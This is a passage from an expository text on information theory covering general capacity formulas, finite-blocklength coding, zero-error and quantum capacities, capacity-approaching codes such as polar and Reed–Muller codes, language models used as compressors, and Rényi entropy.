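Variable-length codes do reach 0.2 digits per symbol. A simple one writes 0 for a sequence that is all tails and otherwise writes 1 followed by the flips themselves. For 1,000 symbols it averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,001 = 201 digits. Entropy is therefore still the limit on average length for this source, but not the limit for fixed-length coding. The two limits are equal when the symbols are independent.

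Similarly, the figure of ½ for the faulty line would be right if a sender had thousands of such lines, each broken or working independently of the rest. About half of them would work, so a code spread across all of them could carry nearly ½ bit per digit with rare errors. A sender with a single line cannot average over its two conditions.

### The Verdú–Han formula

Sergio Verdú and Te Sun Han (1994) found a formula that handles such cases in *A General Formula for Channel Capacity*. It uses the information density of a sent block x and a received block y:

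i(x; y) = log₂ (p(y|x) / p(y))

Mutual information is the average of the information density. For n fair digits sent over the faulty line, the density is about n − 1 bits if the line works, because the output is then far more probable given the input than when the input is unknown. If the line is broken, the density is almost always −1 bit. The density per digit is therefore close to either 1 or 0 bits, with equal probability.

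Verdú and Han replaced the average with the lower edge of this distribution. For a given way of choosing inputs, take the largest number α such that the probability of a density below α bits per symbol goes to zero as blocks grow. Capacity is the highest α that any choice of inputs allows:

C = sup over inputs of sup {α : P[i(x; y)/n < α] → 0}

On the faulty line, the density per digit falls below any given positive α about half the time, so the formula gives zero. For fixed-length compression, the corresponding formula uses the upper edge of the information per symbol, which is 1 for the mixed source.

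The proof uses two inequalities that hold at every block length. Suppose a code has M messages, and let γ be any positive number.

For achievability, a sender chooses codewords at random, and the receiver accepts a codeword if its density with the output exceeds log₂ M + γ. An unrelated codeword passes this test with a probability of at most 2^(−γ)/M, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 2^(−γ). Some code therefore fails with a probability of at most

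P[i(x; y) ≤ log₂ M + γ] + 2^(−γ).

For the converse, take any code with equally likely messages. If the density is at most log₂ M − γ, then the message that was sent has a probability of at most 2^(−γ) given the output. A receiver can name only one message for each output, so it names the right one in such cases with a total probability of at most 2^(−γ). The code must fail with a probability of at least

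P[i(x; y) ≤ log₂ M − γ] − 2^(−γ).

If γ grows more slowly than the block length, both bounds depend on the probability that the information density per symbol falls below the rate. Neither relies on the law of large numbers, so both hold for noise with any kind of memory.

Roland Dobrushin found a sufficient condition, called information stability, for the older formula, which uses the average, to give the right limit (Mittelbach and Jorswieck, 2015, *Coding Theorem and Converse for Abstract Channels with Time Structure and Memory*). Roughly, it requires the density per symbol to settle near its average, which never happens on the faulty line. Ding later proved that the condition is also necessary. It is often hard to check, so other researchers proved coding theorems for particular kinds of memory.

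Hsieh and Yeh (2013), in *Mathematical Foundations for Information Theory in Diffusion-Based Molecular Communication*, studied this problem for a channel in which molecules carry messages by drifting through a fluid. Earlier researchers had calculated the channel's maximum mutual information. Hsieh and Yeh objected that nobody had shown this number to be the highest rate of a reliable code, which left the purpose of the calculations "at least in a shaky situation." They then proved that the maximum mutual information equals the highest reliable rate for this channel.

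The Verdú–Han formula is harder to use because it is so general. One can find the capacity of the 1% channel by comparing input probabilities for a single digit, whereas the general formula requires a search over inputs of every length, followed by a limit. It does more than restate the problem, since it contains no reference to codes or decoders, but for many channels it gives no practical way to calculate the capacity.

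### Blocks of a thousand digits

Even on the 1% channel, a designer who can use only 1,000 digits at a time cannot get near 0.919 while keeping errors very rare. Capacity is the correct limit for unlimited block length, but this designer's task is to send as many bits as possible with a given block length and error probability.

With fair inputs, a digit that arrives intact contributes log₂ 1.98 = 0.986 bits to the information density, and a flipped digit contributes log₂ 0.02 = −5.644 bits. These are the gains and losses of Kelly's gambler. Their average is 0.919 bits and their standard deviation is 0.660 bits. Over 1,000 digits, the total averages 919 bits with a standard deviation of about 21, and by the central limit theorem it is roughly normal. A code that may fail once in a thousand blocks must therefore keep its size, in bits, about three standard deviations below the average.

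Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Verdú (2010) turned this reasoning into an accurate approximation in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*. For the 1% channel it is

log₂ M ≈ nC − z√(nV) + ½ log₂ n,

where V, the dispersion of the channel, is the variance of the information density per digit, here 0.435. As before, z depends on the tolerated chance of failure. For a chance of 0.001, it is 3.09, and at 1,000 digits the result is

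919.2 − 64.5 + 5.0 = 859.7 bits, a rate of about 0.86.

One can check this figure by counting noise patterns. Any set of patterns with a total probability of 99.9% has at least 2^142.8 members. Each codeword needs about that many outputs of its own, and there are only 2^1000 outputs, so no code can carry more than 857 bits. Random codes can carry 855 bits if the receiver picks the codeword nearest to the output. The approximation is therefore a few bits too high, and capacity is more than 60 bits too high.

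| Block length | Rate if 0.1% of blocks may fail | Rate if 10% may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.749 | 0.868 |
| 1,000 | 0.860 | 0.897 |
| 10,000 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.917 | 0.918 |

The columns converge, as the strong converse requires, but slowly. With a 0.1% chance of failure, a code needs blocks of nearly 50,000 digits to reach 99% of capacity. A short code can exceed capacity if it is allowed to fail often. At 1,000 digits, a code that is allowed to fail nine times in ten can have a rate of 0.95.

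The approximation mirrors the one that Kontoyiannis and Verdú gave for compression. Their formula gives a length of 140.3 bits for a description of 1,000 flips of the 1%-heads coin, with a 0.1% chance of failure. The 859.7 message bits and the 140.3 bits describing the noise add up to exactly 1,000, the length of the block.

### No errors allowed

In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), Shannon asked how fast a sender can transmit if the receiver must never make a mistake. That rate is zero on the 1% channel, but it is positive on some other channels.

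Shannon's best-known example has five symbols, 0 to 4, arranged in a ring. Each symbol arrives either unchanged or as the next symbol in the ring, with equal probability. The output has an entropy of at most log₂ 5 bits, and the noise adds 1 bit of uncertainty, so the ordinary capacity is log₂ 5 − 1 ≈ 1.32 bits per symbol.

The receiver can confuse neighbours, because both 0 and 1 can arrive as 1. A sender who uses one symbol at a time and wants no errors can therefore use only two of the five, such as 0 and 2, which conveys 1 bit per symbol. With pairs of symbols, the sender has five safe choices, one more than the 2 × 2 = 4 pairs made from two safe symbols. Morrison's *Shannon capacity of the pentagon* gives the set 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Any two of these pairs differ by two steps around the ring in at least one place, so they can never arrive as the same pair. Five pairs convey ½ log₂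 5 = 1.16 bits per symbol.

Shannon could not rule out that longer codes would do better. László Lovász ruled this out 23 years later, in *On the Shannon Capacity of a Graph* (1979). His proof gives each symbol an arrow of length 1, with perpendicular arrows for symbols that the receiver cannot confuse. For the ring of five, the arrows are arranged like the ribs of a half-open umbrella. Every rib makes the same angle with the handle, and the squared cosine of that angle is 1/√5.

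Each word of k symbols gets an arrow in a higher-dimensional space, such that the cosine between two words' arrows is the product of the cosines between their symbols' arrows. If the receiver cannot confuse two words, their symbols have perpendicular arrows in at least one position. That makes one factor in the product zero, so the words' arrows are perpendicular too. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between any direction and a set of mutually perpendicular arrows add up to at most 1. For the direction that corresponds to the handle, the squared cosine with each word's arrow is (1/√5)ᵏ. A code without errors therefore has at most (√5)ᵏ words, so its rate is at most 1.16 bits per symbol.

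Lovász's method gives an upper bound on the zero-error capacity of every channel, but the bound can be higher than the capacity. Willem Haemers found a channel with 27 symbols for which the bound is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits and the zero-error capacity is at most log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. Zero-error capacity is still defined by a task, as the limit on the rate of error-free communication, though someone choosing a definition by its properties might well have adopted Lovász's formula. The bound is easy to compute, and when it is measured in bits, the bound for two independent channels used together is the sum of their separate bounds.

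For seven symbols in a ring, nobody had found the exact value as of August 2026. The ordinary capacity is log₂ (7/2) = 1.81 bits, and Lovász's bound on the zero-error capacity is 1.730. Whether that bound is exact for rings of seven, nine or any larger odd number of symbols is an open question, according to *Shannon capacity of the 7-cycle*. Lower bounds come from explicit codes. Tandon (2026), in *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity*, traces their history, which in bits per symbol runs as follows:

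| Year | Word length | Number of words | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 5 | 343 | 1.6844 |
| 2002 | 4 | 108 | 1.6887 |
| 2017 | 5 | 350 | 1.6902 |
| 2019 | 5 | 367 | 1.7039 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 134,753 | 1.7040 |
| August 2026 | 500 | over 10²⁵⁶ | 1.7044 |

Polak and Schrijver (2019), in *New lower bound on the Shannon capacity of C7 from circular graphs*, found the 367 words by computer. Joining them in pairs, end to end, gives 367² = 134,689 words of length 10. Itty and colleagues, working with a language model, found a set with 64 more words. They kept all pairs of 359 of the words and replaced the pairs that included any of the other eight with two new families of 8 × 367 words each.

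Gao then found a way to repeat such improvements at increasing lengths. *Lean-verified lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles* (2026) used a stronger version of the method at length 200, and Tandon refined it again at length 500. Together, the 2026 codes closed less than 2% of the gap that remained between the lower and upper bounds in 2019. Nobody has improved Lovász's upper bound for this ring since 1979, so lowering it would need a different idea.

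### Quantum channels

Suppose a channel has five input symbols arranged in a ring, and the receiver can confuse each symbol with its two neighbors. At most two symbols are safe from confusion with each other in a single use, which gives 1 bit, but longer codes can send more than 1 bit per use without error. For ordinary capacity, which only requires the probability of error to approach zero, the single-use formula is exact for classical channels without memory but can be too low for quantum channels.

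A quantum channel carries physical systems that obey quantum mechanics, such as single photons. To send an ordinary message, the sender prepares each system in one of several states, and the receiver measures what arrives. Alexander Holevo, and independently Benjamin Schumacher and Michael Westmoreland, proved in the 1990s that the sender can reach the rate

χ = max [S(average output) − average S(output)],

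with the maximum over all states the sender might prepare and their probabilities. Here S is von Neumann entropy, the quantum counterpart of Shannon's. The formula has the same form as H(Y) − H(Y|X).

On a classical channel, the uncertainty that noise adds to a block is the sum of what it adds to each symbol. But a quantum sender can entangle the systems, preparing them in a joint state that no list of separate states can describe. The noise can then add less uncertainty to two systems together than it would add to any two prepared separately. The true capacity is therefore the limit, as n grows, of χ for n uses divided by n.

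For years it was unclear whether entangled inputs ever increased this rate. Christopher King and Peter Shor proved that they do not for several families of channels, so the formula for one use gives the capacity of those channels exactly. Matthew Hastings (2009) then proved in *Superadditivity of communication capacity using entangled inputs* that some other channels have a χ for two uses that is more than twice the χ for one, so the formula for one use underestimates their capacity.

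Shannon argued for a logarithmic measure by appealing to the feeling that two identical channels should have twice the capacity of one. The true capacity always doubles in this way, because a code for many uses of the pair is also a code for twice as many uses of the single channel. But for Hastings's channels, the χ of the pair is more than twice the χ of the single channel.

Wang (2026), in *Classical capacity of quantum channels is extensively superadditive*, proved that two different quantum channels used together can have a true capacity for ordinary messages greater than the sum of their separate capacities. In the family of channels used in the proof, the excess grows in proportion to the number of qubits, the two-level systems that the channels take in and put out.

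An axiom requiring capacities to add would have seemed as reasonable as any of Shannon's axioms for entropy, but it would have excluded the correct answer. Wang's result also limits the use of capacity as a common unit, because engineers can no longer work out what two quantum channels can carry together from their separate capacities alone.

The failure is more extreme when the task is to deliver quantum states intact. Graeme Smith and Jon Yard (2008), in *Quantum Communication with Zero-Capacity Channels*, described two channels that can do this when used together, though neither can do it at all alone. Toby Cubitt and colleagues (2015) then proved that for any number n, some channel has a positive capacity even though the relevant formula gives zero for every block of up to n uses, so no fixed number of uses is enough to find out whether a channel can carry quantum states.

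### Capacities that no algorithm can compute

David Elkouss and David Pérez-García (2018) proved in *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* that, for some classical channels, one cannot tell how long the blocks must be in a formula that takes a limit over longer and longer blocks. This makes the formula impractical for those channels.

A finite-state channel has a memory with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the input symbol and the current state together determine the probabilities of the output symbol and the next state. No algorithm can compute the capacity of every such channel to within a fifth of a bit from the channel's description. This is true even for channels with 4-bit input symbols, 1-bit output symbols and 6 bits of memory.

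The proof turns an unsolvable problem about probabilistic automata into a question about capacity. A probabilistic automaton reads a string and moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbols it reads. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string leads it to an accepting state with high probability. Elkouss and Pérez-García built channels that carry information well only if such a string exists, so an algorithm that computed their capacities could also decide whether the string exists.

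Unlike the faulty line, these channels are information stable, so the older formula, the limit of the maximum mutual information per symbol, gives their capacity correctly. An engineer might work out the capacity of one particular channel by a special argument, and a program that searches longer and longer codes may find steadily better rates. But no general procedure can determine when the program has come within a fifth of a bit of capacity.

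## From existence proofs to codes that approach the limits

A random code with blocks of 100 digits and a rate of 0.65 needs a list of 2⁶⁵ codewords, which would fill about 460 million one-terabyte disks. Every extra message digit doubles the list. Shannon knew of no explicit series of codes that approached capacity, apart from trivial and limiting cases. He thought this was probably no accident, because a good code resembles a random sequence, which is hard to produce by an explicit rule.

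The sender doesn't need the list. For 850 message digits and blocks of 1,000, the sender can choose 850 random strings of 1,000 digits, one for each message digit, which take up only 850,000 digits in total. To encode a message, the sender adds the strings that correspond to its 1s, column by column and without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Pfister, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) note in *Reed–Muller Codes Achieve the Symmetric Capacity on Finite-State Channels* that the random-coding argument still works for such codes, because the difference between any two codewords is still random.

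The receiver's problem is harder. The best decoder picks the most plausible of all 2ᵏ codewords, where k is the number of message digits. Costello and Forney point out in *Channel Coding* (2006) that a straightforward search takes about 2ᵏ steps.

Gkekas, Mitsiou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computability of Finding Capacity-Achieving Codes*, proved that a program can in principle find a good code for any memoryless channel with computable error probabilities and any rate below capacity. The program tries every code of every length until one works. This search is impractical because there are 2³²⁰ ways to list even 32 codewords of ten binary digits each. Engineers lacked a code that they could build, store and decode with a reasonable amount of time and memory.

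### Compressing without a codebook

A Huffman code grows in the same way, because it needs a codeword for every possible block. A block of ten flips of the 1%-heads coin needs 1,024 codewords, and a block of a hundred flips would need 2¹⁰⁰.

Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, calculates the codeword from the message instead of looking it up. Take a source that produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, an example from *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024). The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives the lower 80% to A and the upper 20% to B. To encode AAB, it proceeds as follows:

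1. The first A narrows the interval to 0–0.8.
2. The second A keeps the lower 80% of that, 0–0.64.
3. The B keeps the upper 20% of what remains, 0.512–0.64.

The encoder then looks for a short binary fraction that stays inside the interval whatever digits follow it. Here 0.1001 works, since every fraction that begins with these digits lies between 0.5625 and 0.625, so the codeword is 1001. The decoder repeats the subdivisions and identifies which part contains the number at each step.

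The width of the final interval equals the probability of the message. A message of probability p therefore needs at most log₂(1/p) digits, rounded up, plus one. This exceeds log₂(1/p) by less than two digits, however long the message is. A thousand flips of the biased coin take fewer than 83 digits on average, compared with an entropy of 81. The encoder does one small calculation per flip.

Both methods require known probabilities, but in 1977 Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel devised a compressor that works without them. It finds the longest stretch of upcoming text that has already occurred and writes a pointer to the earlier copy. After "abracad", it can encode "abra" as "go back seven letters and copy four". The popular program gzip does this, searching the previous 32 kilobytes, and then applies Huffman coding to the result.

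The pointers' length per symbol approaches the entropy without anyone calculating the entropy. If a stretch of text has probability p, it last occurred about 1/p symbols ago on average, and writing down a distance of that size takes about log₂(1/p) binary digits. Aaron Wyner and Ziv turned this reasoning into a proof for sources whose statistics stay the same throughout. Convergence is slow because each pointer must also record the length of the match, and this overhead shrinks only gradually as the memory grows.

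### Language models as compressors

Arithmetic coding needs only a probability for each possible next symbol, so it can use any program that estimates those probabilities. The decoder runs the same program on the text it has recovered so far and gets the same probabilities. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) explains that arithmetic coding suits this kind of compression better than Huffman coding because it adapts easily when the probabilities change from one symbol to the next.

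*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the compressed length is almost exactly the sum of log₂(1/p) over the symbols, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. Developers train language models to make this sum small. Its average exceeds the entropy by the relative entropy, which is the number of extra bits needed because the model is wrong.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, ran the first large test. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and compressed them with standard programs and with language models. The models had to work on separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the standard programs below could use the whole file. The figures are compressed size as a share of the original:

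| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,409% |
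| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008% |

Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even lower compressed sizes for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4% of the originals. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

The last column matters if the receiver does not already have the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and the model saves 0.15 gigabytes compared with LZMA2. At that rate, the savings would offset the size of the parameters only after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. The training data also included Wikipedia, so it may have contained much of the test file. The 8.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about the entropy of English unless one counts what the parameters store.

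Smaller models avoid part of this problem. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) reports that models with millions of parameters can compress new data better than gzip, LZMA2, PNG and FLAC, even when the model's size is added to that of the compressed data. They reduced audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC.

A compressor can also start with an untrained model and train it on the file as it goes, while the decoder does the same with the recovered text. *StateSMix* (2026) takes this approach and compares earlier programs on the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. Lempel–Ziv programs need about 2.0 bits per byte. NNCP, a transformer that trains during compression, needs 1.19, and CMIX, which blends thousands of predictors, needs 1.17. But CMIX processes only 0.5 to 5 kilobytes a second, so compressing the file takes from about six hours to more than two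 days.

Most users settle for less compression. *OpenZL* (2025) tested the program zstd on Wikipedia text. A fast setting shrank the file to 41% of its size, while a thorough one shrank it to 28% but was nearly 170 times slower. Researchers are also trying other kinds of model, such as the diffusion language model in *Diffuse to Compress* (2026), which fills in masked words within a window of text. Longer windows give the model more context, but the amount of computation grows with the square of their length.

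If a coin's probabilities are known, we can calculate exactly how far a compressor is from the entropy limit. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so each new record for compressing text only lowers the upper bound on its entropy. Shannon's early estimate works out to about 2.4 bits per letter. The best programs now compress Wikipedia files to half that, but the comparison is loose because the files contain markup as well as prose.

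### Closing the gap to capacity

Channel engineers had a firmer target, because they could calculate the capacity of the channels they cared about. Their usual model was a radio or telephone line with random electrical noise. If the line has bandwidth W, and the signal is S times as powerful as the noise, its capacity is W log₂(1 + S) bits per second. This formula also gives the minimum power needed for reliable communication at a given rate. A system's gap to capacity is the ratio of the power it uses to that minimum, in decibels. A gap of one decibel means 26% more power than the minimum, and a gap of three decibels means about twice as much.

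Costello and Forney calculate that sending digits without any code, at one error per 100,000 digits, takes six times the necessary power, a gap of 7.8 decibels. Early codes closed only part of this gap. Marcel Golay's 1949 code, which corrects any three errors in a block of 23 digits, saves 2.3 decibels of energy per message bit at the same error rate. Such codes were short, and their receivers lost roughly 2 decibels by rounding every signal to a 0 or a 1 before decoding, which discarded information.

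The early designers also pursued a stricter goal than Shannon's. They tried to make the codewords as different from one another as possible, which guarantees the correction of every pattern with up to a certain number of errors. Random codes reach a rate of 0.859 if they must correct every pattern with 1% of digits wrong, and 0.919 if they may fail on rare patterns, as Shannon's task allows (Abbe and Sandon, 2023, *A proof that Reed-Muller codes achieve Shannon capacity on symmetric channels*).

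In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes, which came within 0.7 decibels of the limit. A turbo encoder feeds the message to two simple encoders, one of which receives the digits in shuffled order. Each simple encoder has its own decoder. The first decoder estimates how likely each message digit is to be a 1 and passes the estimates to the second, which refines them and passes them back. After several rounds the two usually converge on the right message, without either having to search through all the codewords.

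Low-density parity-check codes use the same kind of exchange. Robert Gallager invented them around 1960, but they attracted little interest until the 1990s. Like Hamming's code, they require groups of digits to have even sums, with many groups and only a few digits in each. The decoder alternates between digits and groups, using each group to update its estimates of how likely the group's digits are to be wrong. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung, Forney, Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke designed such a code with a calculated gap of 0.0045 decibels to the Shannon limit.

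| Method | Gap to capacity | Extra power |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 500% |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 17% |
| Low-density code, 2001, simulated with blocks of 10 million digits | 0.04 dB | 1% |
| Low-density code, 2001, calculated for unlimited block length | 0.0045 dB | 0.1% |

The 0.0045 figure describes the design in the limit of infinitely long blocks. The simulation, which used a somewhat simpler code, is a better guide to what equipment could do, though even its blocks are too long for most uses.

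### Polar codes

Nagargoje (2018), in *Codes That Achieve Capacity on Symmetric Channels*, describes the earlier schemes as extremely close to capacity in practice, but not provably so. Forney proved in the 1960s that combining a short code with a long one can reach any rate below capacity in manageable time, but the short code relies on exhaustive search, and the computation required grows extremely fast as the rate nears capacity. Arıkan (2008), in *Channel polarization*, found codes with a definite construction rule, a fast decoder and a proof that they achieve capacity. Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the degradations of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels*, call Arıkan's codes the first capacity-achieving family with low-complexity encoding and decoding.

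The idea is easiest to see on an erasure channel, which loses each digit with probability ε, but the receiver can see which ones are missing. Its capacity is 1 − ε. Suppose the sender has two digits, u₁ and u₂, and transmits u₁ + u₂ (again without carrying), then u₂.

The receiver works out u₁ first. This takes both transmitted digits, so u₁ stays unknown with probability 2ε − ε². Once u₁ is known, either transmitted digit is enough to find u₂, which stays unknown only if the channel loses both, with probability ε². If ε is ½, these chances are 75% and 25%. Two equally bad uses of the channel have become a worse one and a better one. The sender can then combine two copies of this pair in the same way, and so on:

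| Steps | Channel uses | Chance that each digit stays unknown, if the receiver knows the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 75%, 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 94%, 56%, 44%, 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 99.6%, 88%, 81%, 68%, 32%, 19%, 12%, 0.4% |

Each step leaves the average unchanged, because 2ε − ε² and ε² add up to 2ε. But it splits every chance into a higher and a lower one, unless the chance is already 0 or 1. After many steps, nearly all the chances are close to 0 or 1, and since their average is still ε, the share close to 0 must be about 1 − ε. The sender puts the message in the positions where the chance is close to 0 and fills the others with digits the receiver already knows.

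Arıkan proved that the same thing happens on every memoryless channel with two input symbols. The share of nearly perfect positions approaches the mutual information for fair inputs, which equals the capacity if the channel is symmetric. Capacity is then the fraction of channel uses that one can convert into nearly perfect ones. The work grows only as N log N for blocks of N digits. Encoding a block of about a million digits takes some ten million additions.

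The right positions in Arıkan's construction depend on the channel, and he could find them both efficiently and exactly only for erasure channels. Mori (2009), in *Performance and Construction of Polar Codes on Symmetric Binary-Input Memoryless Channels*, gave a method that works for all symmetric channels and requires computation proportional to the block length. Fifth-generation mobile networks now use polar codes for control signals and low-density codes for data.

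*Source Polarization* (2010) uses the same transformation to compress a source, storing only the positions that remain unpredictable, whose share approaches the entropy. It derives the channel code from this source code. On the 1% channel, the noise behaves like flips of the 1%-heads coin, so after the transformation about 8.1% of its digits are unpredictable and the rest can be predicted from earlier ones. The sender puts digits the receiver already knows in the unpredictable positions, so the receiver can read off the noise there, predict it everywhere else and subtract it. The message occupies the remaining 91.9% of positions.

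Shannon's theorems would be true even if nobody could build codes that approach their limits. The theorems allow unlimited computation, which matters a great deal for some sources. A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a random key of 256 binary digits into a million digits. The entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but if the generator is secure, no fast program that sees only the output can compress it appreciably. For the standard channels, designers can plan with capacity because practical codes approach it. If approaching it had required infeasible computation, capacity would still be the right answer to Shannon's question, but designers would have needed another number to plan with.

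### An old code that also reaches capacity

Reed–Muller codes date from 1954 and use the same transformation as polar codes, with a simpler rule for placing the message. The sender puts the message in the positions that affect the most transmitted digits, whatever the channel. In the two-digit step, for example, u₂ affects both transmitted digits, while u₁ affects only one.

Coding theorists had long suspected that Reed-Muller codes reach capacity. Kudekar, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Reed-Muller Codes Achieve Capacity on Erasure Channels*, proved it for erasure channels using only the symmetry of the codes. Abbe and Sandon then proved it for all symmetric channels with two input symbols, with the probability of any error in a block tending to zero. Pfister and colleagues extended the result to a broad class of channels with memory, where the codes reach the best rate for equally likely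 input symbols if the sender scrambles the digits at random. Their result concerns the error rate for individual symbols.

These proofs assume a decoder that finds the most probable answer, however much computation that takes. Arıkan had shown that his fast decoder fails for long Reed–Muller codes on erasure channels. Abbe, Sandon and Sprumont (2026) report in *Tensor Reed-Muller Codes* that no known decoder for these codes is both reliable and polynomial-time in the block length when the rate stays fixed as blocks grow.

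They avoided this problem by changing the code. Their simplest version arranges the digits in a grid. Each row belongs to a Reed–Muller code so short that the decoder can try every possibility, which corrects nearly all the errors. Each column belongs to a longer code that adds very little redundancy and corrects the remaining errors. With a third dimension, decoding a block of n digits takes time proportional to n log log n, only slightly more than the time needed to read them.

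Encoding can take even less computation. *Capacity-Achieving Codes with Inverse-Ackermann-Depth Encoders* (2025) proves that some capacity-achieving codes have encoding circuits whose size is proportional to the block length and whose number of layers barely grows. No one yet knows whether any of these codes also has an efficient decoder.

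## Other information measures put to the same test

Researchers have proposed dozens of information measures since 1948. Rubboli, Regula and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic measures of quantum information*, review many of them and ask whether each one is the answer to a precise and physically meaningful question. They report that some measures satisfy every axiom on their list but have no known application. For others, researchers found the question only long after they had the formula.

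### Rényi entropy and the price of long codewords

Rényi obtained his family of entropies by weakening an axiom, then himself found a problem whose answer depends on one of them. Csiszár describes it as a version of twenty questions with randomly chosen questions. Each question sorts n objects into groups, and each object lands in group i with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest. Identifying one object takes about (log₂ n)/H questions, where H is Shannon's entropy. Telling all n objects apart takes about (2 log₂ n)/H₂, where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2.

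Order 2 appears because telling all the objects apart means separating every pair. One question leaves two given objects together with probability Σpᵢ², so k questions all leave them together with probability (Σpᵢ²)ᵏ = 2^(−kH₂). There are about n²/2 pairs, so unseparated pairs become unlikely once kH₂ exceeds 2 log₂ n. With a million objects and the probabilities of the four-letter source, the formulas give about 11 questions to identify one object and 26 to tell them all apart.

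In 1965 Campbell found a compression task for the other orders. In Shannon's task, a codeword of six digits costs twice as much as one of three. Campbell let the cost grow exponentially, as 2^(tℓ) for a codeword of ℓ digits, and converted the average cost back into a length:

L(t) = (1/t) log₂ Σ p 2^(tℓ)

If every codeword has the same length, L(t) equals that length. As t approaches zero, L(t) approaches the ordinary average length. Campbell proved that no uniquely decodable code has an L(t) below the Rényi entropy of order 1/(1 + t), and that codes for long blocks come as close to it as desired.

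With t = 1, each extra digit doubles the cost and the order is ½. The converse then takes one line:

(Σ √p)² = (Σ √(p 2^ℓ) × √(2^(−ℓ)))² ≤ Σ p 2^ℓ × Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ Σ p 2^ℓ

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and the second is Kraft's. Taking logarithms turns the left side into the Rényi entropy of order ½ and the right side into L(1). For the four-letter source, the limit is 2 log₂ 1.914 = 1.87 digits per letter. The ideal lengths are 1.44 digits for A, 1.94 for B and 2.44 for C and D. These are closer together than the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, which minimize the ordinary average.

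| Code for the four-letter source | Average digits per letter | L(1) per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 110, 111 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Two digits for every letter | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best code for pairs when t = 1 | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| Limit for long blocks | 1.75 | 1.87 |

When each extra digit doubles a codeword's cost, the code that reaches Shannon's limit is no better than giving every letter two digits. Such costs can arise when a long codeword might overflow a memory buffer. *On nonlinear compression costs* (2023) shows that minimizing the exponential average can also minimize the chance that a codeword exceeds a set length, and gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the Rényi limit.

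The theorem also holds for t between −1 and 0, which covers the orders above 1. Suppose a line loses each digit with probability 29%, and a codeword counts only if all its digits arrive. A codeword of ℓ digits then succeeds with probability 2^(−ℓ/2), so t is −½ and the order is 2. For blocks of N letters from the four-letter source, the best code succeeds with probability roughly 2^(−1.54N/2). The figure of 1.54 is therefore correct for this problem, although it is not the limit on average length.

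### Guessing

In 1996 Erdal Arıkan found another use for the Rényi entropy of order ½. Suppose an attacker tries to identify a secret message by asking "Is it this one?" about one candidate at a time. The best strategy is to go from the most probable candidate to the least. For long messages of N independent letters, the average number of guesses then grows roughly as 2^(NH), where H is now the Rényi entropy of order ½.

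For 1,000 letters from the four-letter source, Arıkan's bounds place the average number of guesses between 2^1,863 and 2^1,874. About half of all messages are found within roughly 2^1,750 guesses, as expected from Shannon's entropy. The average is far higher because some improbable messages come so late in the list.

Guessing and coding with an exponential length penalty share the order ½ because one can turn a list of guesses into a code. If the attacker numbers the guesses in binary, the kth guess gets a codeword of length ℓ ≈ log₂ k, so the penalty 2^ℓ is about k, the number of guesses. *On the Conditional Smooth Renyi Entropy and its Applications* (2018) credits Arıkan and Neri Merhav with pointing out this connection, and extends it to attackers who may give up and codes that may fail.

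### Compressing quantum states

John von Neumann published his entropy for quantum systems in 1927, while working on their thermodynamics. It applies Shannon's later formula to the eigenvalues of the density matrix, which summarizes everything measurements on a system can reveal. In 1995 Benjamin Schumacher proved that this entropy is the limit on how far quantum states can be compressed.

Suppose a source emits photons that are polarized either vertically or at 45 degrees, with equal probability. A written record of the polarizations would take one bit per photon. The source's density matrix has eigenvalues 0.854 and 0.146, so its von Neumann entropy is 0.60 bits. Less than one qubit per photon is enough because no measurement can reliably tell the two polarizations apart, so there is less information to preserve.

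The encoder must not find out which polarization each photon has, since measuring the photons would disturb them. Schumacher's method uses the direction halfway between the two polarizations. A photon of either kind would pass a filter in this direction with probability 85.4%. Measuring N photons this way would give results like N flips of a biased coin, with about 2^(0.60N) typical sequences.

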